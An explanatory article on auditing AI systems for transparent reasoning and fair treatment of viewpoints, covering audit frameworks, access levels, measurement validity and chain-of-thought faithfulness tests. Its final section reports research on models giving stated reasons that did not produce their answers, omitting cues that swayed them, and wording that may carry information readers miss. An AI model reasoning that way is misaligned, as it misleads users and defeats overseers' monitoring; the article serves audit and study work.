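# Auditing AI systems for transparent reasoning and fair treatment of viewpoints

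## What does it mean to audit an AI system against a non-technical criterion?

In an audit of an AI system, someone with a defined degree of independence examines the system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Some criteria are technical, such as a maximum error rate. Others are social norms. For example, many people expect an AI system to show how it reasons and not to favour one side of a political or moral dispute. Norms like these appear in company policies and in some US and EU rules, and auditors have begun to test chatbots and social media feeds against them.

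Suppose a regulator asks an auditor whether a chatbot with millions of users is open about its reasoning and fair to competing views. If the regulator had asked about arithmetic instead, the auditor could give the chatbot a few thousand problems and count how many of its answers matched the answer key. The auditor would still have to make choices, such as how hard the problems should be, but nobody would dispute which answers were correct.

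Fairness and openness are normative criteria, which state how a system ought to treat people or ideas and depend on a value judgement. An auditor has no set of correct answers against which to check fairness. Suppose the auditor asks a chatbot for one essay in favour of rent control and one against. Both essays are competent, but one ends with a paragraph of caveats, and someone has to decide whether the caveats are unfair. If the evidence on rent control is lopsided, honesty may require them. Openness is difficult to audit because, although the chatbot will readily explain any answer, the auditor has no independent record of how the chatbot produced the answer to compare with the explanation.

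### The parts of an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. To decide which studies to include, they defined an audit as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, made to hold someone to account. Under this definition, a benchmark score that a development team publishes about its own model is not an audit, though an auditor may use it as evidence.

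The auditor is the person or organisation that examines the system, and the audited party is the company responsible for it. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the accounting profession's international standard for examining matters other than past financial results, every examination also has at least one other party, the intended users of the auditor's report. For the chatbot, these might be regulators, schools or voters, who cannot examine it themselves.

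A criterion is the statement against which the auditor judges the system. Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a finding. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms, defines evidence broadly to include documents, databases, interviews and tests. The conclusion is the auditor's reported judgement on whether the system meets the criterion. A score alone is not a conclusion, because someone must also decide what score is enough, such as whether a chatbot meets the criterion if it gives both sides equally detailed help in 92 of 100 pairs of requests.

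ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five characteristics of a suitable audit criterion (relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability) and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. It also suggests a test for loosely worded laws. If two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under a law, the law is probably too vague to serve as a criterion by itself. "The chatbot treats political views fairly" fails this test. One company could point to essays of equal length for left and right, another to answers that follow expert opinion regardless of which side it favors, and both could claim to comply. "Opposing views receive equal engagement" at least distinguishes between the two companies, though "engagement" still needs a definition.

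Even a clear criterion is only one of several an evaluator could choose. In the IAASB's example of customer satisfaction, one evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. These measures could easily give different results for the same shop. The IAASB's standard also allows a narrower audit. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can examine that aspect, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject. So an auditor can report on whether a chatbot refuses left-wing and right-wing requests at the same rate, provided nobody presents the result as a finding about fairness in general.

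### Chatbots and recommendation feeds

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) explain in *Auditing large language models* that the model's core training task is to produce the most likely continuation of a piece of text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text from the internet, then adjust it with a much smaller set of examples and, often, people's ratings of its answers. The result is a huge collection of numbers, with no readable rule about abortion or tariffs that an auditor could look up, so the auditor has to learn how the model behaves largely by testing it.

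The company builds a product around the model, usually adding a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users mostly do not see. Many current models also write a chain of thought, text that comes before the final answer and reads like the steps taken to reach it. Most auditors reach the model through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send thousands of prompts automatically. Few auditors can afford to pay people to read thousands of answers, so many use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric.

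Mökander and colleagues recommend separate audits of the company's governance, the model before release, and the applications that run on it. The separation matters for transparent reasoning and fair treatment of viewpoints because a company can change how a chatbot discusses politics by editing the system prompt, without changing the underlying model.

A recommendation feed, such as the stream of posts on a social network, typically shows posts or videos by other people rather than writing its own. The platform's software estimates which items in a large pool each user is likely to watch, click or share, and orders the screen accordingly. Two users rarely see the same feed, and an auditor cannot simply ask the feed how it treats a topic. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes methods for studying such systems, ranging from reviewing the code directly to having real or simulated users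 interact with the algorithm while the auditor records what happens. A simulated user is a test account that the auditor runs to imitate a person with certain interests.

### Two kinds of transparency, and fairness

"Transparency" can mean two things. Transparency about the system means documenting what data the company used, what instructions it gave the model, and what its own tests found. Transparency about a particular answer means giving the reasons that actually produced it, such as the considerations that led a chatbot to recommend one pension over another. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. A company can publish hundreds of pages about its model while the chatbot gives users plausible reasons that played no part in producing its answers.

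*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand its processes and decisions. In the paper's account, a system is auditable if someone can evaluate it independently and systematically, whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. For example, a company that opens its logs to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement makes its system more auditable without telling the public anything new.

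Fairness between viewpoints is separate from transparency. A chatbot that openly explained that its owner had told it to favour one party would be transparent but unfair. For chatbots, fairness concerns treatment and is usually called even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposing political sides similar help, depth and quality. For feeds, fairness concerns exposure. Amplification is the exposure a feed gives some content relative to what that content would get under a stated baseline, such as a feed in chronological order. A platform can apply one formula to every post and still heavily amplify one side if that side's posts attract more clicks.

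### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, the company's own staff do the work. Birhane and colleagues count this as an audit only if those staff, or the audit process, are adequately separate from the engineering of the system. In a contracted external audit, the company hires an outside organisation. In an uninvited outside audit, journalists, academics or campaigners choose the target and have no contract with the company. In a well-known example from 2016, which Verma and colleagues cite, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour.

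The literature has no standard names for these arrangements, so readers who move between papers can seriously misunderstand a term. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired outside firm "external", while Birhane and colleagues call such a firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company it audits.

| Arrangement | Cen and Alur | Birhane and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
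|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own audit team | internal | internal | internal |
| Outside firm under contract | external | internal | external |
| Outsider without a contract | third-party | external | external |

The contract determines what the auditor may see and publish. Internal auditors can see a great deal, but companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard internal audits as credible. Uninvited auditors can publish what they like but struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues note that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods after publication.

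Contracted auditors fall somewhere in between, and recent engagements at AI companies illustrate their terms. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that fact.

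OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an arrangement with four outside organisations. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit Transluce, one of the four, described its part as a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Many safety researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. These engagements all concern safety rather than viewpoint fairness, but an auditor who wanted a chatbot's system prompts or usage logs would have to negotiate over much the same points.

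### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs, as any user of ChatGPT does. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model itself, including its weights and internal computations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "gray-box" for access in between, where the auditor gets some extra material such as the chain of thought or samples of internal logs. METR had gray-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought through the API. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the findings of the company's own evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists further possible sources, including system prompts, board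 minutes, staff interviews and user complaints.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system. Query results come from the system itself, whereas a design document may not describe what the company built. Querying also protects trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets auditors test hypothetical cases before release. Cen and Alur also identify two serious blind spots, since outputs do not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what querying misses. Access to a model's internals lets an auditor interpret it more thoroughly and run stronger attacks on it, and access to documentation lets an auditor aim tests at likely weak points.

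The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough. Whether it is enough seems to depend on the norm being audited. An auditor can learn a lot about whether a chatbot writes better essays for one side than for the other by requesting both essays many times, though this may not explain the difference. It is harder to establish from outside whether a stated reason was the real reason, because the stated reason is also output. Auditors of feeds often lack access to the pool of posts from which the platform chose. Without it, an auditor who sees few posts from one party cannot tell whether the platform held them back or that party's supporters posted less.

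### The financial audit as a model

Writers on AI auditing often start from the financial audit, with good reason. It is the most familiar case of outsiders examining highly sensitive records to tell the public whether a company's claims are credible. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, to the financial statement, and the company's safety and security measures to internal financial controls. Financial auditors also have long experience with conflicts of interest, some of it bad. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was partly checking arrangements it had helped to design.

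No standard for giving competing views a fair hearing has the authority that the International Financial Reporting Standards have in accounting. Those standards set out how to count revenue or value a building, so two competent accountants with the same ledgers should arrive at similar figures. It is hard to see who could issue an equivalent for the treatment of viewpoints, since people who disagree about politics also tend to disagree about what neutral treatment would be. The tools for AI auditing are also unsettled, and Verma and colleagues contrast it with auditing in finance, healthcare and software, where metrics and procedures are established.

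The division of labour often differs too. In a financial audit, the company prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement, and uses "direct engagement" for one in which the auditor does the measuring. Outside tests of a chatbot's fairness are mostly direct. The auditor picks the topics, writes the prompts, chooses the grader and reports the result, so a reader has to trust the auditor's choices as well as their honesty.

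A settled standard would help with this only up to a point. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and researchers who studied those audits found that one could meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which cites that work, describes a similar gap in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. An auditor there can plausibly claim to have followed the standard without producing what its creators intended, and the standard then gives the audit unearned credibility.

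## How does a broad norm become something an auditor can score?

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI auditors did. They can't observe democracy or ideology directly, so they infer them from things they can count or rate. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a way to do this that separates disputes about what a concept means from disputes about whether someone has measured it well. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to chatbots and other generative AI. They argue that concepts such as reasoning and stereotyping are as abstract and contested as the ones political scientists study, so AI testers should use the same methods.

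### From concept to score

The background concept is the full range of meanings people give a word. The researcher picks one explicit definition from that range, the systematised concept, which must specify what observable things would count as evidence. Indicators are variables that capture those things, such as how often a certain kind of phrase occurs. Scores are the resulting values for particular cases. Wallach and colleagues also treat measurement instruments as a separate level. These are the tools that turn an indicator into a number, such as instructions for human raters or a formula for combining results.

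The running example is text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses which groups to cover, then lists language patterns that demean people, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Raters count how often each pattern occurs in an answer and add up the counts to get the answer's score.

Mistakes can enter at every step. The definition may omit something important, such as slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Often there is hardly a definition at all. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to jump straight from a general idea to a test, and they cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping from 2020 and 2021. Both benchmarks' definitions of a stereotype were so loose that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

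An indicator may also be a poor proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that US healthcare providers used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for their needs. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

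Even with a good definition and a sensible proxy, the instrument may not do what the definition requires. A software bug might drop one indicator from the total, or the test cases might look nothing like real use. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from the UK benefits system, based on a Human Rights Watch investigation. Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period that began when they submitted the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefit as a result. The developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever the start date.

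That check tests reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A rater who always gives long answers high marks for honesty is reliable, but the marks aren't valid because they reflect length rather than honesty.

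### A worked example

Suppose a public agency runs a chatbot that tells people whether they are likely to qualify for housing support. The agency promises that the chatbot will be "transparent about its reasoning" and hires an auditor to check.

The promise could mean many things, including publishing the chatbot's instructions, showing its chain of thought, citing the law or admitting doubt. The auditor and the agency agree to call a reply transparent if it shows the claimant which rule it applied, which facts it relied on and which necessary facts are missing, and if the answer depends on the reasons given. This definition doesn't require the agency to publish the chatbot's instructions, which a journalist might consider essential, so the auditor should disclose that choice in the report.

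Experienced caseworkers write 100 test cases for each of four indicators. For each case, two benefits advisers mark the chatbot's behaviour as a success or a failure, and a third settles disagreements. An indicator's score is the percentage of successes. The table gives invented results for two competing chatbots.

| Indicator | Observable | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply shows the rule | Share of replies that name the relevant rule in the official handbook | 96 | 78 |
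| The reply shows the facts | Share of replies that mention every fact on the caseworkers' list | 94 | 77 |
| The reply shows the gaps | Share of replies that point out a necessary fact missing from the question | 90 | 79 |
| The answer depends on the reasons | Share of cases in which changing a fact the reply called decisive changes the answer as the stated rule implies | 52 | 76 |
| Average | | 83 | 77.5 |

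The auditor still has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same evidence. If a chatbot needs an average of 80 to pass, A passes and B fails. If it needs at least 75 on every indicator, A fails and B passes.

Averaging looks like a mistake here because it lets a strength make up for a weakness, though that may be reasonable for some pairs of indicators. In almost half of the altered cases, A's answer did not change with the fact that A had called decisive. A's excellent citations don't compensate for this, and arguably make it worse, since claimants have more reason to believe an explanation that quotes the handbook. The definition also joins its requirements with "and", so a rule that requires a system to meet every minimum fits it better. Wallach and colleagues call this kind of fit structural validity.

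Requiring every minimum has its own problems. Someone has to justify the number 75, and B cleared it by a single point on one indicator, which on 100 cases could easily be luck. A decent system is also more likely to fail by chance when it has to meet four minimums instead of one. If a chatbot's true success rate were 80% on every indicator, and the four results were independent, it would still miss at least one minimum about three times in ten. More test cases and a stated margin of error would help.

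Some commercial auditors grade by the worst result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas does this, using published test results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tests measured how often the model revealed an email address that someone had put into the conversation. It did so in 0% of trials when simply asked, 51% after the tester showed it one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the highest severity sets the grade, here an E. The average disclosure rate, 45%, would hide the main finding, that the model protected the address when simply asked but revealed it in most trials after seeing even one example.

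Converting rates into severities also requires judgement. Eticas gives its top severity to disclosure of information from a conversation when the rate reaches 60%, but to leaks of personal data from the model's training when it reaches 30%, because the user at least knows that the information is in the conversation. The firm published these thresholds as a worked example but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders cannot examine the judgements behind those.

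### What each framework asks the auditor to produce

The auditor of the benefits chatbot now has a set of scores. What the agency receives depends on the auditing framework.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) arranges the steps as a tree of values, criteria, indicators and observables. Transparency would be the value, "the claimant can see the reasoning" might be a criterion, and the table above supplies indicators and observables. The auditor grades each of six values on a label modelled on the energy rating of a fridge. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that co-led the group, says the label is meant to give graded ratings instead of a yes or no.

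The group deliberately leaves it to regulators and users to decide which grade is acceptable. To help them, it sorts uses of AI into five classes by how severe the possible harm is and how much the affected person depends on the decision. In the highest class, nobody should use an algorithmic decision system. A housing-support chatbot would presumably need a better transparency grade than a film recommender. The engineering association VDE, the group's other leader, turned the model into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. It covers five values and includes a separate procedure for aggregating indicators.

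Ethics-based auditing, which Jakob Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi helped to develop, checks whether the past or present behaviour of an organisation or system is consistent with stated principles, which the organisation may choose itself. The auditor verifies the organisation's claims and makes sure that its records would let it answer questions from authorities or people affected by a decision. For the benefits chatbot, this would mean asking who at the agency is responsible when an explanation is wrong, and auditing the system again after each major change. The findings are meant to inform the agency's own ethical deliberation and don't tell its managers what to do.

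In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) propose a criterion audit, which is meant to give a firmer result. An independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be specific enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each, and the system must satisfy all of them to comply. The auditor publishes the finding on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, and the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed. With minimum scores of 75, chatbot A would fail this audit.

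Lam and colleagues have used the framework for audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and wrote 14 main criteria for these audits. One criterion requires the company to disclose its impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups, but sets no minimum. Other criteria cover whether the company has defined its terms and can justify its choices, such as counting interviews instead of job offers as success. A pass therefore shows that the company has analysed its tool acceptably and has somebody in charge of the risks, but a jobseeker could easily take it to mean that the tool is fair.

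### Testing whether the scores are valid

None of these frameworks guarantees that the scores measure transparency. Scores for an abstract concept can't be checked against an answer key, so social scientists look for several kinds of indirect evidence. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and insist that each is a matter of degree. Four of them can be turned into practical tests for the benefits chatbot.

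Content validity is the extent to which a measure captures all the relevant parts of a concept and nothing else. To check it, the auditor could ask claimants, welfare advisers and lawyers who handle appeals to list what a person needs to see to understand or challenge an answer. Most of them might mention the date of the rule, because housing rules change every April and an out-of-date rule looks like a current one. The four indicators would not cover this, however carefully the advisers had marked the replies.

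To test convergent validity, the auditor compares the scores with an established measure of the same concept. Experienced welfare advisers could read a sample of conversations and rate how well each reply shows its reasoning, without seeing the auditor's scores. If the two sets of ratings differ widely even though the advisers used the same definition, one of the measures is probably faulty. If the advisers used their own idea of transparency, the definitions themselves may differ. Agreement can also mislead when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending, would probably agree with other tools that, like it, use arrests as a proxy for crime.

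Discriminant validity is the extent to which a measure does not pick up other concepts. Long, polite replies may look more transparent than short ones. To test for this, the auditor could add two paragraphs of courteous filler to some replies and have new advisers mark them. The scores should stay the same. The auditor could also check whether replies that tell people they qualify get higher marks than replies that turn them down, since advisers may mark good news more generously. A modest correlation between transparency and accuracy is harmless, because a chatbot that applies rules carefully will probably be both more accurate and better at explaining itself.

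Predictive validity is whether the scores predict something relevant that the indicators did not include. The auditor could plant an error in a set of replies, such as the wrong household size, and show them to volunteers in the position of the claimant. If the scores are valid, volunteers should find the error more often in high-scoring replies than in low-scoring ones. This test seems the most persuasive of the four, because the point of showing reasoning is largely to let people catch mistakes. It is also probably the most expensive, so an auditor on a small budget will be tempted to skip it.

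Wallach and colleagues warn that an instrument valid in one context may fail in another. Even if the four indicators passed all of these tests, an auditor who reused them for a chatbot that gives medical advice would have to repeat the tests.

### Are the principles too vague or too contested to audit?

Some critics doubt that auditors should start from ethical principles. Organisations have published more than 80 sets of AI ethics principles since 2016, and *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint that many are abstract and "toothless". A member of the European Union's own expert group called its guidelines "deliberately vague". An audit is useless if it tests a principle so broad that almost any system satisfies it.

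The benefits example suggests that an auditor can check the specified commitment without scoring "transparency" in general. Medicine has gone through the same process. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) describes how doctors and researchers turned respect for a patient's autonomy into the requirement of informed consent, which they divided into disclosure, comprehension and voluntariness. Hospital ethics committees and review boards then worked out what each condition requires in practice, which differs between an emergency room and an ordinary clinic. They are still refining the rules after decades, but they don't treat consent as too vague to check. AI has no equally established network of committees, so the company or the auditor often has to write the specification.

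It may also depend on what is easiest to measure. Papademas and colleagues analysed 938 tools for trustworthy AI that the OECD had catalogued by July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, often in the form of documentation, while comparatively few tools dealt with explainability, the ability to understand a system's decisions. An auditor of the benefits chatbot would find plenty of templates for documenting the system but much less help with what matters to a claimant, which is understanding the system's decisions.

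The objection from disagreement is harder to answer, because people can specify the same principle precisely but differently. This happened with COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool confirmed both claims, since each holds under its own definition of fairness.

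Both definitions of fairness gave clear, checkable answers about COMPAS. The remaining disagreement was about which kind of error matters more, so the case doesn't show that contested norms can't be audited. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should conduct such debates openly, as debates about values. When a value judgement is hidden in a formula, the people it affects have little chance to object. The same difficulty arises, perhaps more sharply, when people disagree about what counts as fair treatment of political viewpoints.

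In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) object that principles give practitioners little guidance and that technical fairness tools leave out ethical reflection. They start instead from capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Whether a technology expands someone's capabilities depends on conversion factors, which may be personal, social or environmental. A bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands but does little for someone in a desert. Similarly, a chatbot could score 100 on all four indicators and still be useless to a claimant who cannot read the reply or has no realistic way to appeal.

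This is a good criticism of the four indicators, which measure only what the chatbot writes. It is less convincing as an argument against auditing specified commitments, because capabilities need to be specified too. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose list of central capabilities they use, leaves unclear what minimum level a government must secure. They also present their approach as a way to improve ethics-based auditing, using medical AI as the example. An auditor could apply their point by adding an indicator, such as the share of claimants who manage to lodge a challenge after reading a wrong answer.

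So an audit can check a specified commitment without settling the ethics, but its result is only as valuable as the commitment. If the agency had promised only that replies would name a rule, chatbot A would have passed with 96%. That result would have been accurate but useless to most claimants.

### Who chooses the criteria?

The choice may fall to a legislature, a standards body, the audited organisation or the auditor. The New York City law explicitly requires only an analysis of whether a hiring tool affects groups differently. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment because they consider a purely mathematical view of bias too narrow, but other auditors might not add them. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, or companies from shopping around for a lenient audit. They also note concerns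 that companies may shape the standards.

Wallach and colleagues recommend fully defining what is being measured before building any instruments, so that people without technical training can take part. A claimant who may have nothing to say about the code that aggregates the scores can still easily say whether a definition of transparency leaves out something important.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 laypeople, recruited online, to assess descriptions of government AI systems drawn from 13 scenarios, such as allocating public housing or detecting immigration fraud. While 81.5% named at least one group that the researchers had judged to be at risk, participants on average identified only about half of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually noticed risks connected with race or national origin but often missed those connected with age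 or parenthood. Their risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step in the severity that the researchers had assigned to the scenarios.

The researchers judged participants against their own list, so a "miss" may sometimes have been a reasonable disagreement. Participants had also passed a short screening on AI bias and seen a worked example featuring a social worker concerned with housing and jobs, which may have steered them towards similar concerns. They were assessing descriptions of systems that mostly did not affect them, and actual claimants might notice more.

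On general questions about fairness, about 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should pursue their main goals alone and leave such concerns aside. If the same people answered both questions, nearly 40% must have agreed with both. An agency that asked the public to endorse "transparent reasoning" would probably get equally broad and uninformative support. It would learn more by showing claimants two replies to the same question and asking which one they could use to challenge a refusal.

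## How can an auditor test whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones?

The fourth indicator for the benefits chatbot, a rough test of faithfulness, was whether changing a fact that a reply called decisive would also change the answer. Researchers cannot yet read a model's real reasons from its internal computations, so they change the question or the reasoning and check whether the stated reasoning accounts for what happens to the answer.

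### Why readable reasoning can mislead

Suppose the chatbot turns down a claimant and says that her savings are over the limit. They are, and the handbook contains that rule, so a welfare adviser would find the explanation plausible. But if the chatbot would have given the same answer had she had no savings, because of something else in her message, the explanation is unfaithful. The adviser could not have discovered this by reading the explanation more carefully, because faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the computation behind the answer, whereas plausibility depends on the text and its reader.

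Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. The model may settle on an answer and then produce a justification for it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, although the words do not describe the computation that the writing makes possible. Or the exact choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. No single test detects all three, so Davies and Bearman want companies to report results from several tests rather than a single score.

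Researchers often treat readable reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, examined 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Adding a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the features changed the answer. Later researchers turned this into a standard test. The auditor asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

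Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), including an expert's opinion, an answer left in the question's metadata and grading code that gives the answer away. They found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cues only 39% of the time, according to Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

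The score is a simple fraction:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

The denominator leaves out every question where the model kept its original answer. The invented results below, for two models that each answered 100 questions with a cue, show why.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stayed the same | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, reasoning mentions the cue | 45 | 0 |
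| Answer switched to the cued option | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, reasoning mentions the cue | 10 | 8 |
| Mentions as a share of all 100 questions | 55% | 8% |
| Mentions as a share of switched answers | 25% | 80% |

Counted over all 100 questions, X looks far more open than Y. But most of X's mentions come from cases in which it noted the professor's opinion and then ignored it. When the cue did change X's answer, the reasoning usually left it out. Y had nothing to disclose in 90 cases, and the wrong denominator penalises it for each of them. (Y's 80% rests on only ten cases, so an auditor would want many more questions before relying on it.)

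A switch can also happen by chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question on different runs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this by running each question many times with and without the cue. They then calculate the smallest share of the cued answers that the cue must have influenced:

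minimum share = (rate with cue − rate without cue) ÷ rate with cue

If a model picks option A in 10% of runs without the cue and 40% with it, the cue influenced a minimum share of 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, of the A answers given with the cue. The score is the mention rate among those answers divided by this share, capped at 1. If the reasoning credits the cue in 25% of them, the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33. The share is a minimum because the cue may also have influenced some answers that the model would have reached anyway. The method scores a set of answers and cannot identify which ones the cue caused. A model could also get a perfect score by listing every detail of the prompt as an influence in its reasoning.

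An auditor still has to decide what counts as mentioning a cue. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a cue changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and scored each one in three ways. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% of the reasoning chains acknowledged the cue. When a panel of language models also judged the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. A separate model judged that 69.7% of the chains treated the cue as an actual reason for the answer.

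The gap was widest for cues that appeal to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and the stricter question gave 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view but then argues for A on other grounds passes under the panel method and fails under the stricter question. The stricter standard seems closer to what faithfulness means, but it relies more on the grader's judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, though that study also used different prompts and a different model version. A published mention rate therefore means little unless the auditor also publishes the grading instructions.

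The cue test may also be becoming less useful. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, used the clues much less than earlier models and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few switched answers to count. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and expect the problem to get worse as models improve. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that the test has stopped working. Either way, an auditor should report the number of switched answers alongside the mention rate, because when a model resists the cues, the auditor learns that it is robust but little about its honesty.

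### Shortening or altering the reasoning

The auditor can also change the chain of thought, rather than the question, and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded sentences, and found that the models could often still reach the same answer.

*CASE* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In the filler version, the auditor records the model's answer, replaces the whole chain with dots, and asks for the answer again:

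filler score = questions whose answer changes ÷ all questions

If 150 of 500 answers change, the score is 0.30, and the other 350 answers apparently did not depend on the text. In the early-answering version, the auditor splits the chain of reasoning into sentences and asks for an answer after each one. If the answer is fixed after two sentences of a twenty-sentence chain, the remaining eighteen probably did not produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

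An auditor can also paraphrase the model's chain of reasoning while keeping its meaning the same. If the model then solves fewer problems, the exact wording was helping it in a way that a reader could not see.

All these scores need a baseline. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical prompts can produce different answers and explanations, so a single run proves little. If 10% of answers change when the auditor repeats the question, a filler score of 0.30 overstates the effect of removing the text.

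An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. A person who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out a correct calculation, and tearing up the paper would not change the answer. The working was unnecessary but not misleading, unlike the explanation about savings. If the auditor inserts a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a broader objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and not how the model works inside.

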